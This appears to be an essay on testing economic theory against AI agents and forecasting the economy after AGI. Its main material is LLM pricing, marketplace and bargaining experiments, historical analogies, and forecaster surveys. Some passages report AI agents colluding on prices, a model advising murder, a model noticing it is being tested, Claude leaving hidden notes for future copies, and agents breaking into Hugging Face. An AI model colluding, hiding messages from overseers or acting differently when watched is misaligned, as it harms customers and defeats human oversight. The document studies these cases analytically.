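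Hadfield and Koh compare the result to an incomplete contract and conclude that AI agents do optimise something, but nobody can be sure what. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and the model then advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin.

In a milder example, Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online. A textbook seller would have accepted and made a profit of about $85, but the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to people who asked. The shop lost money, and Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too quick to agree with customers.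 Newer models with better tools later did much better, so the first result was a poor guide to AI shopkeepers in general.

### Whether AI agents have consistent preferences

Many economic theorems require agents to rank their options consistently. Suppose Ann buys basket A when basket B would have cost less, and later buys B when A would have cost less. No single ranking explains both purchases. Economists score the consistency of a series of purchases from 0 to 1. A score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear if one ignores savings of up to 5 per cent of the budget.

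In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 choices of this kind about risk, time, generosity and food. Its average consistency scores were above 0.997, higher than those of human subjects, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026). People do badly on stricter tests. *GARP-EFM* (2026) describes a portfolio experiment in which only 20 of 154 people made 50 choices without a contradiction. But language models can become much less consistent when told to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert, according to a 2025 finding by Wen that *Revealed Rationality* also cites.

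In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve newer models to choose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of how much a return varies). All twelve got a perfect score for preferring a higher return at a lower risk, and their choices were rarely circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The order of their preferences seldom changed, so this effect matters mainly when a model is nearly indifferent between the original two.

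All twelve models disliked risk, but the strongest dislike was almost four times the weakest. Given a choice between a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, Qwen 3 (8B) would prefer the riskier investment and Ministral 3 (8B) the safer one, on Buchanan and Foster's estimates. So if someone asks an AI agent to invest her savings and doesn't mention risk, the agent's attitude to risk will depend on who built it. Buchanan and Foster could also retrain a model to adopt an attitude they had chosen. An economist who treats such agents' wants as given, as Robbins treated people's wants, ignores the developer's role in setting them.

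The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Reasoning before choosing might make agents' choices more consistent, or it might introduce contradictions.

### AI sellers that keep prices high

Pricing experiments test a theory about how agents affect one another. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each copy saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The copies couldn't talk to each other, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. In 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, they kept prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor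 usually increases sales.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average, 22 per cent above the competitive price, so two years of progress in AI had not removed the effect.

Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. They reset earlier GPT-4 runs to a chosen round, replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the market again. Prices rose substantially. This is an advantage of experiments on AI, since researchers can't return a human manager to an earlier state and change one thing.

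According to the theory of repeated games, sellers keep prices high only if they care enough about the future profits that a price war would cost them. An instruction to prefer earlier profits should therefore have lowered prices, but the average barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. Either the theory doesn't describe these agents, or the instruction didn't make them impatient. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation. In its experiments, sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 were given different time horizons, and pairs that ignored the future charged competitive prices. The table shows what happened when other conditions changed.

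| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data than the other | 7% |
| One model about twice the size of the other | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The first criterion requires changing one premise at a time. When the models were of unequal size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. This result is the most relevant to superintelligence, since one might have expected the stronger seller to undercut the weaker one. However, the gap between the two models was small, and a much stronger seller might have no use for a follower.

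A single experiment can mislead about AI sellers in general, because a different set-up can lead to the opposite conclusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied firms with identical products, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. Language models that saw all past prices and posted a new price each round kept prices high against each other. When the models instead saw only summaries of past results and chose, every 25 rounds, how likely they were to charge each possible price, prices fell towards the competitive level.

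Stopping an experiment too early can also mislead. Bichler and colleagues found that markets of simpler learning algorithms typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle near the competitive price. An economist who stopped after 300 rounds could have mistaken slow learners for a cartel. These results count against using the theory of repeated games to predict which price AI sellers will choose. They don't refute the theory itself, which shows only that high prices are possible among patient sellers.

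### Markets with AI on both sides

The first welfare theorem assumes that buyers choose the best thing they can afford. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested whether AI buyers do this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where AI assistants shopped for customers and other agents sold on behalf of restaurants and contractors. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit. In larger markets they did much worse, and all of the models tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easy to compare offers, but this helps only if the agents do compare them.

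In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees. In December 2025, each employee received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then negotiated without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either the more capable Opus 4.5 or the less capable Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $38. People still rated the two models' deals as equally fair, with average scores of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

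This experiment is a good test of bargaining between unequal agents because only chance determined who had the better agent. The weaker agents still traded, as comparative advantage would suggest, but on worse terms, and the people they represented mostly didn't notice. The experiment can't show whether a strong agent would rather trade than steal, because no agent could take a bicycle without paying for it. The pricing experiments and the Microsoft market have the same limitation, so they can test theories of prices but not theories about who respects property.

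An AI agent that can recognise a test might behave differently once real money is at stake, so experiments on AI agents may be less reliable than Hadfield and Koh expected. They thought such experiments would be unusually reliable because agents would be unable to distinguish a laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. Later the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that someone was probably testing it.

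### What counts as one agent

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 against itself 21 times. As evidence about AI in general, this is closer to questioning one person 21 times than to questioning 21 people. Economists studying markets also have to decide whether to count copies of a system as one agent or many, and the answer depends on the theory they want to test.

How well Condorcet's jury theorem applies to copies of an AI agent depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the estimates of *N* copies is then only as accurate as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 copies are only as accurate as about five independent estimates. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors shared by copies in many firms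 could turn small shocks into large ones. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading.

For theories of competition, goals matter more than shared mistakes. The two copies of GPT-4 were rivals because they worked for different firms. If one owner had run both, their high prices would have been ordinary monopoly pricing. But rivals that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side runs a program that cooperates if the other side's program is identical and defects if it isn't. Both then cooperate, even if they meet only once, because switching programs would make the other side defect. People can't do this because they can't read each other's intentions directly. AI agents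 could do it only if they could verify which program the other side was running.

Memory also makes it hard to say whether an agent is one agent or several. Each time GPT-4 set a price, it had only the market history and notes "written by a previous copy of yourself". One could call this a single seller with a memory or 300 sellers passing notes. Changing the notes changed the prices, so whoever controls an agent's notes partly controls the agent. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Instructions raise the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theory of consistent choice assumes a single chooser, but a model that chooses differently when told to act as an economist and as a biotechnology expert may be better described as two choosers.

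A court needs someone to hold responsible. Hadfield and Koh discuss two solutions. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for it, although courts rarely hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee. Or the law could make agents legal persons with their own assets, much as Salib and Goldstein propose, but an agent that expected to lose a case could move its assets to a copy of itself. A judge who wanted to punish the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face would have to decide whether to treat them as separate defendants, treat them as one, or punish only the company that ran them.

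### When settlers signed treaties and when they fought

We can use history to test what happens when the strong can take things by force, which the market experiments leave out. In "Raid or Trade?" (1994), Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why white settlers in North America sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes seized it. They counted the treaties and battles in each decade. Treaties were much more common than battles in the early decades of the United States, but from the 1850s battles far outnumbered treaties, with hundreds of battles in each of the next two decades.

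Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to who paid for the fighting. At first, settlers who wanted a war often had to fight it themselves in local militias. After the Mexican War of 1846–48, and even more after the Civil War, a standing army did the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere paid for it. An example with invented numbers shows how this shift could lead to war. A piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to a tribe, and each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost the settlers 30 and the tribe 20.

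1. The settlers expect to gain 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 from a war, so they will pay up to 50 for the land.
2. The tribe expects to gain 0.8 × 60 − 20 = 28, so it will sell for anything above 28. The two sides can agree on a price in between.
3. The army then takes over 25 of the settlers' costs. The settlers now expect to gain 75 from a war and will pay at most 25, so no treaty is possible.

If the tribe had known it had only a 20 per cent chance of winning, it would have expected to lose 8 by fighting and would have sold for almost nothing. War in this example therefore requires both a low cost of fighting and a mistake about who would win.

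The comparison meets the first criterion fairly well, because the cost of fighting changed while the parties stayed much the same. But Congress may have enlarged the army because it expected more battles. Congress also stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, so the absence of treaties after then is partly due to that change in the law.

The comparison does worse on the second criterion. The settlers had more people, weapons and resistance to European diseases, but they weren't more intelligent. The Lakota and Cheyenne still destroyed much of a cavalry regiment at the Little Bighorn in 1876. A superintelligence might be nearly certain of winning a war at a cost of 1. In the example, it would then pay at most 1 for land worth 100. There might be no war, but the treaty would hardly protect anyone. Some American treaties were like this. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away their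 nation's land in the Southeast without its government's approval. The army later forced the Cherokee out, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

Thompson cites "Raid or Trade?" among works showing that people can cooperate without a state to enforce agreements. The early decades it covers support that conclusion, but the later ones support the opposite. Inferring from the early treaties that a superintelligence would trade with us, or from the later wars that it would not, means selecting the evidence by its outcome.

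### Traders who had to pay first

Weaker people have sometimes kept some bargaining power for a long time. Thompson's argument about payment in advance comes from Peter Leeson's "Trading with Bandits" (2007), about west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed middlemen travelled inland from the coast for ivory, rubber and beeswax, and were often strong enough to plunder the villages they reached. The villagers responded by keeping little in stock and offering to deliver goods later if the middlemen paid first. A middleman then found little to steal, and once he had paid, he had a reason to keep the villagers who owed him goods alive and at work.

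The villagers' method depended on the middlemen being unable to force them to work. King Leopold II of Belgium, who personally owned the nearby Congo Free State, had the power to force people to work there. From the 1890s, his agents took women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. A superintelligence that could defeat any human army would be in a position more like Leopold's than the middlemen's.

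The Congo is also a difficult case for Olson, who expected a settled ruler to do less damage than bandits passing through. Impatience is one explanation that fits his theory. The companies that collected wild rubber expected competition from new plantations in Asia, so they had little reason to protect later harvests. An AI that expected to replace human workers within a few years would likewise have little reason to protect their long-term welfare.

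### Ants, termites and a careful shopper

The economist Gordon Tullock tested economics on animals. In a 1971 article, he compared the coal tit, a small bird that hunts for insect larvae in pine cones, to a careful shopper. He treated the time a bird needed to find a larva as the larva's price, and argued that the birds took fewer larvae where finding them took longer. In *The Economics of Non-Human Societies* (1994), he asked how ants and termites divide up work without wages, contracts or anyone in charge. He answered that each insect has inherited preferences and responds to what it finds around it, for instance by repairing a damaged wall.

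Thompson takes Tullock's work on creatures much less intelligent than people as a sign that economics can also predict the behaviour of superintelligences. That work supports Friedman's view that agents can behave as if they were weighing trade-offs without calculating anything. But it doesn't meet the criterion of a comparable gap, because a theory that works for creatures less capable than people may not work for more capable agents. Ants may be a better model for copied AI systems. Workers in a colony are close relatives and mostly don't reproduce, so they have little to gain at one another's expense. Copies of an AI system with a single goal might also cooperate without contracts.

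Argentine ants show how large such a group can become. In southern Europe, one colony stretches for about 6,000 kilometres along the coast, and ants from opposite ends accept each other as nestmates because they smell alike. They drive out native ants, which supply them with nothing, but guard aphids for the sugary liquid they produce. Ants sometimes eat the aphids they don't need.

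## How to state a conclusion when the assumptions are in doubt

Experiments on AI agents and comparisons with history leave many premises untested. Nobody knows, for instance, whether a government with AI soldiers would go on protecting its citizens' property. A social scientist whose argument depends on such a premise still has to decide what to publish. Suppose the question is whether people could live on their savings if AI did all the work. There are five options:

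- **A narrow model.** Someone with $500,000 in shares that return 10 per cent a year after inflation can spend $50,000 a year indefinitely. The economist adds that this holds only if the state still enforces her ownership and her shares do as well as other people's.
- **A broad analysis.** The economist also asks whether the government would still need voters, who would command its army and whether AI systems would gain by seizing the shares, then estimates how likely each outcome is.
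- **A set of scenarios.** The economist describes what happens if the government protects the shares, taxes them heavily or loses control of the country, without saying which is most likely.
- **A bound.** However people divide the shares, the owners can't together receive more than the economy produces.
- **Silence.** The economist says that nobody can answer the question yet.

Kulveit thinks both broad analyses and narrow models are sound. A broad analysis follows the argument into politics and military technology if it leads there, which forecasts and policy advice require. A narrow model is useful if its author works hard to say where it applies. Kulveit warns against presenting a narrow model as a broad analysis, which can happen without anyone lying. For example, a paper lists its assumptions, a summary leaves them out, and a post about the summary changes "wages rise in this model"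 to "wages will rise". When critics object, the paper's defenders point to the mathematics, which is usually correct.

One economist who replied to Kulveit blamed academic journals, whose reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups. That may explain why narrow models are so common, but it doesn't explain why people drop the caveats when they summarise those models.

### Ten assumptions and one multiplication

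Kulveit illustrates the danger with a hypothetical analysis that takes ten assumptions for granted, any of which could reverse the result if false. If each has a 60 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. They are unlikely to be, because several depend on whether AI remains a tool or becomes an agent with its own aims. Suppose these two outcomes are equally likely. In each row of the table, an assumption still has a 60 per cent chance of holding overall.

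| Chance that each assumption holds if AI remains a tool | Chance that each holds if AI becomes an agent | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 40% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 17% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

The probability that all ten assumptions hold could be at most 60 per cent, and only if they were either all true or all false. It could also be zero, because some assumptions conflict. Kulveit gives the example of economists who treat AI as capital that anyone can buy and copy, but also expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable. That expectation is hard to defend if copies are cheap.

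The result also depends on how likely each assumption is and how many of them the conclusion needs. If ten independent assumptions each had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be about 60 per cent. With the original probabilities, if the conclusion needed only seven of the ten, the chance would rise from 0.6 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Kulveit offers his numbers as an illustration, not as estimates.

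The 0.6 per cent is also not the chance that the conclusion is true. If every failed assumption reversed a yes-or-no answer, two failures would cancel out, and the answer would be right almost exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. That supports Kulveit's view that such work has almost no practical value, but it doesn't make the opposite conclusion likely.

In the third row of the table, all ten assumptions hold 35 per cent of the time if AI remains a tool and almost never if it becomes an agent. An economist would therefore remove much of the doubt by starting the conclusion with "if AI remains a tool".

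### Conclusions that need fewer assumptions

Another approach is to report only what many models agree on. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models in which machines can do essentially all work. They conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, but that wages might rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter. This approach helps readers see which conclusions are firm. But agreement among models is weaker support when they share an assumption, and growth models usually assume that property is secure.

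Conclusions stated as bounds need even fewer assumptions. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026, according to *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026), and at that rate it would equal world output by the end of 2029. Customers can't spend more on a company's products than the world produces, so unless world output starts growing as fast, the company's growth must slow, though this accounting doesn't show when.

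The growth formula *sB* − *d*, which a technical note by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving also derives, gives another bound, because investment can't exceed output. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, growth can't exceed 28 per cent a year, even if people invest everything. This is true whoever owns the machines and whatever the owners want, though an invention that raised *B* would raise the limit.

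Physics also limits growth. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the Sun as humanity uses. If energy use doubled every year, people and machines would need all of it within about 13 years. They would be competing for land long before then, since land covered in solar panels can't also grow much food. But these limits are all too loose to help someone choose between forecasts of 2 per cent and 20 per cent growth.

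Kulveit thinks much economic modelling of the world after AGI leaves people more confused than if they had admitted they didn't know. If Vinge was right that our models must be discarded, the only honest choice would be to say nothing. But a government that gets no advice still has to set pension ages, and it will probably assume that the future resembles the past. Silence about wages in 2060 is easier to defend than silence about which premises those wages depend on.

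### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports the signatories' view that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did.

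Acemoglu signed the statement, although he had estimated a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over a decade. Korinek, whose most extreme scenario for 2030 has growth of 15 per cent a year, signed it too. Both were able to sign because "may" and "could" are compatible with either forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in Fortune that the signatories don't claim to have the answers. In a Wall Street Journal survey a month earlier, eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

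People can have good reason to act without agreeing on a forecast. If preparing costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worthwhile even when the loss is only 5 per cent likely. But people need to know which preparations would help. The statement quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) ends by calling for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". AI can complement people's work only while some work remains that people do better or more cheaply, or that customers want a person to do. The recommendation therefore suits a future in which the assumption of human dominance still partly holds, and offers less if that assumption fails completely.

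### The Stanford indicators

The lab that organised the statement also tracks twelve American indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list, for signs that explosive growth has begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that in the May 2026 readings, seven indicators showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By 1 July, the rating for interest rates had moved from neutral to mild. The results below, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), include that change.

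| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| None | Growth in output, in output per hour, in overall productivity and in energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's costs ultimately go to capital |

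The lab calls this "no decisive evidence". To grade an indicator, it fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates what would have happened since if the trend had levelled off in 2010. A reading higher than 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95 per cent as strong. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would count as at least mild evidence. Six do, which at first looks like more than chance.

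But both strong indicators have been rising since long before modern AI. They get a high grade because the lab compares them with a baseline in which the trend stopped, so an old trend can count as strong evidence merely by continuing. The lab did this deliberately, because it regards persistence as evidence. That makes sense for judging whether the economy is coming to depend more on capital, but it is little help in judging whether AI has sped this up.

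A sudden acceleration would also take months to show in the indicators, because they mostly measure effects that have already happened and the lab averages each series over a year.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds a boom in data centres but only small effects on jobs and productivity so far. Wall Street economists expect American growth of 1.9 to 2.5 per cent in 2027, according to *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (The Business Times, 2026).

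### What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts turned out

The most useful survey for this purpose is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public considered three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents said how likely each scenario was, then forecast the economy both overall and conditional on each scenario. The table gives their median forecasts of annual US growth in the late 2040s.

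| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Even in that scenario, the median economist gave growth only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 7 per cent, far below the 20 per cent that a fully automated economy could reach if machines were cheap. They may be right, because the scenarios describe what AI can do, and regulation or slow adoption could delay its use. But some may also have assumed, out of habit, that labour would stay scarce.

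Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that, for long-run outcomes, most of the experts' disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Such differences can be large. In 2024, Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.5 to 1.3. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both estimates came from the same formula with different inputs.

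Only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a forecasting tournament, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, superforecasters more so than experts. This is a reason to raise the 14 per cent probability that economists gave to rapid progress. It is weak evidence about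 the 3.5 per cent growth they expect if rapid progress happens, because test scores don't measure economic effects.

### Predictions of economic rupture that failed

In March 1964, a group of scholars, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The group included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights. On automation, they argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour. They concluded that jobs could then no longer distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income.

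American unemployment was about 5 per cent that year. By 1969 it had fallen to 3.5 per cent, and the number of Americans in work has since more than doubled. Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would do any human work by 1985 was also wrong. John Maynard Keynes did better in 1930, when he predicted that rich countries would be four to eight times richer within a century, but he was wrong that people would then work about fifteen hours a week.

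This record justifies caution, especially about dates. Clever people have repeatedly seen machines take over some tasks and concluded too soon that the rest would follow. But events didn't refute the memorandum's conditional claim that if production stops needing people, most of them can't get an income from wages. The memorandum was wrong that the machines of its time met this condition.

A list of failed predictions also breaks the rule against choosing cases by their outcomes. Forecasters who expected continuity have made large mistakes too, as the 2022 tournament shows. The choice of period also matters. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth looks steady over the last 150 years but not over the last 10,000. Even if ten predictions of rupture had all failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from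 a short record, would give the eleventh a one in twelve chance of being right.

People who make radical claims can help by stating them in a form that could prove false. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 per cent in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak prevents a recovery from a recession from being counted as new growth. If output fell by 10 per cent and then rose by 15 per cent, it would be only 3.5 per cent above its old level. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 per cent. The odds may not match the bettors' beliefs exactly, because winnings would be worth less to someone who was already much richer.

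### Whether AI could do the economics

If people can't work out what happens after AGI, AI might do it for them. In November 2026, Hindustan Times republished a report by The Economist on how well AI does economics. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which AI agents write papers on the effects of government policies. He and a colleague had an AI system check 1,000 of these papers. It found errors in all of them, and at least one severe error in 842. The Economist and Refine, a company that verifies research, then checked 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026 and found a grave error in one in ten.

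These figures exaggerate the gap between AI and human economists. The journal papers had passed expert review, while the AI papers came straight from the agents, and the checkers used different methods. A fairer test would compare the AI papers with economists' first drafts. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by having AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from their data and a description of the methods. When the results differed, the AI and the original authors were at fault about equally often, and with better AI models, the humans were at fault in a larger share of cases.

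AI is weaker at coming up with ideas, which is the part of the work that matters most here. One comparison found that AI-written papers fall short of published ones mostly in their ideas rather than their execution. In another study, AI did better in fields with a large literature, and there is little literature on economies without human dominance. But AI can already apply a list of doubtful premises that someone else has drawn up. Kulveit had Claude Opus 4.6 do this with *Capital in the 22nd Century* and judged its analysis basically correct.

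In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, though it has an interest in the answer because superforecasters are its business. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the part of the same contest in which forecasters start from a market's estimate, and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that estimate. No market yet has a record of pricing life after AGI, so even the ability to match a market would be of little help in forecasting it.

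A superintelligence might eventually do better than any economist, but people would have to decide whether to believe it. They could check its proofs and short-term forecasts, but would find it harder to check its choice of premises, particularly in a study of whether AI systems should own property.

### Rewriting a claim as a conditional forecast

"Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have well-paid work, however good AI becomes." The theorem doesn't settle pay, which also depends on the price of compute, on how much customers want human work, and on whether workers are worth the trouble of hiring. A forecaster can write these into the claim, using things that someone could measure:

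> Suppose AI becomes able to do nine tenths of today's paid work as well as people do, governments still enforce contracts, and laws and customers reserve less than a tenth of spending for human work. If machine-hours then sell for less than twice what they cost to provide, there is a 70 per cent chance that median American pay, adjusted for inflation, will be lower five years later. If they sell for more than ten times their cost, the chance is 30 per cent.

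The percentages are illustrative, and a forecaster would have to defend them. But this version lets people find out where they disagree. Someone who accepts Noah Smith's argument could agree with both percentages but expect compute to stay scarce. This version also shows how the forecast matters for decisions today. If the conditions were 20 per cent likely by 2040, and cheap and scarce compute were equally likely, this path would add 10 percentage points to the overall chance of a fall in pay.

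Nobody can score a conditional forecast if AI never meets its conditions, so a forecaster could avoid being proved wrong by choosing far-fetched conditions. One remedy is to make a similar forecast for a single occupation, such as translation, where AI may meet the conditions decades before it meets them across the whole economy.
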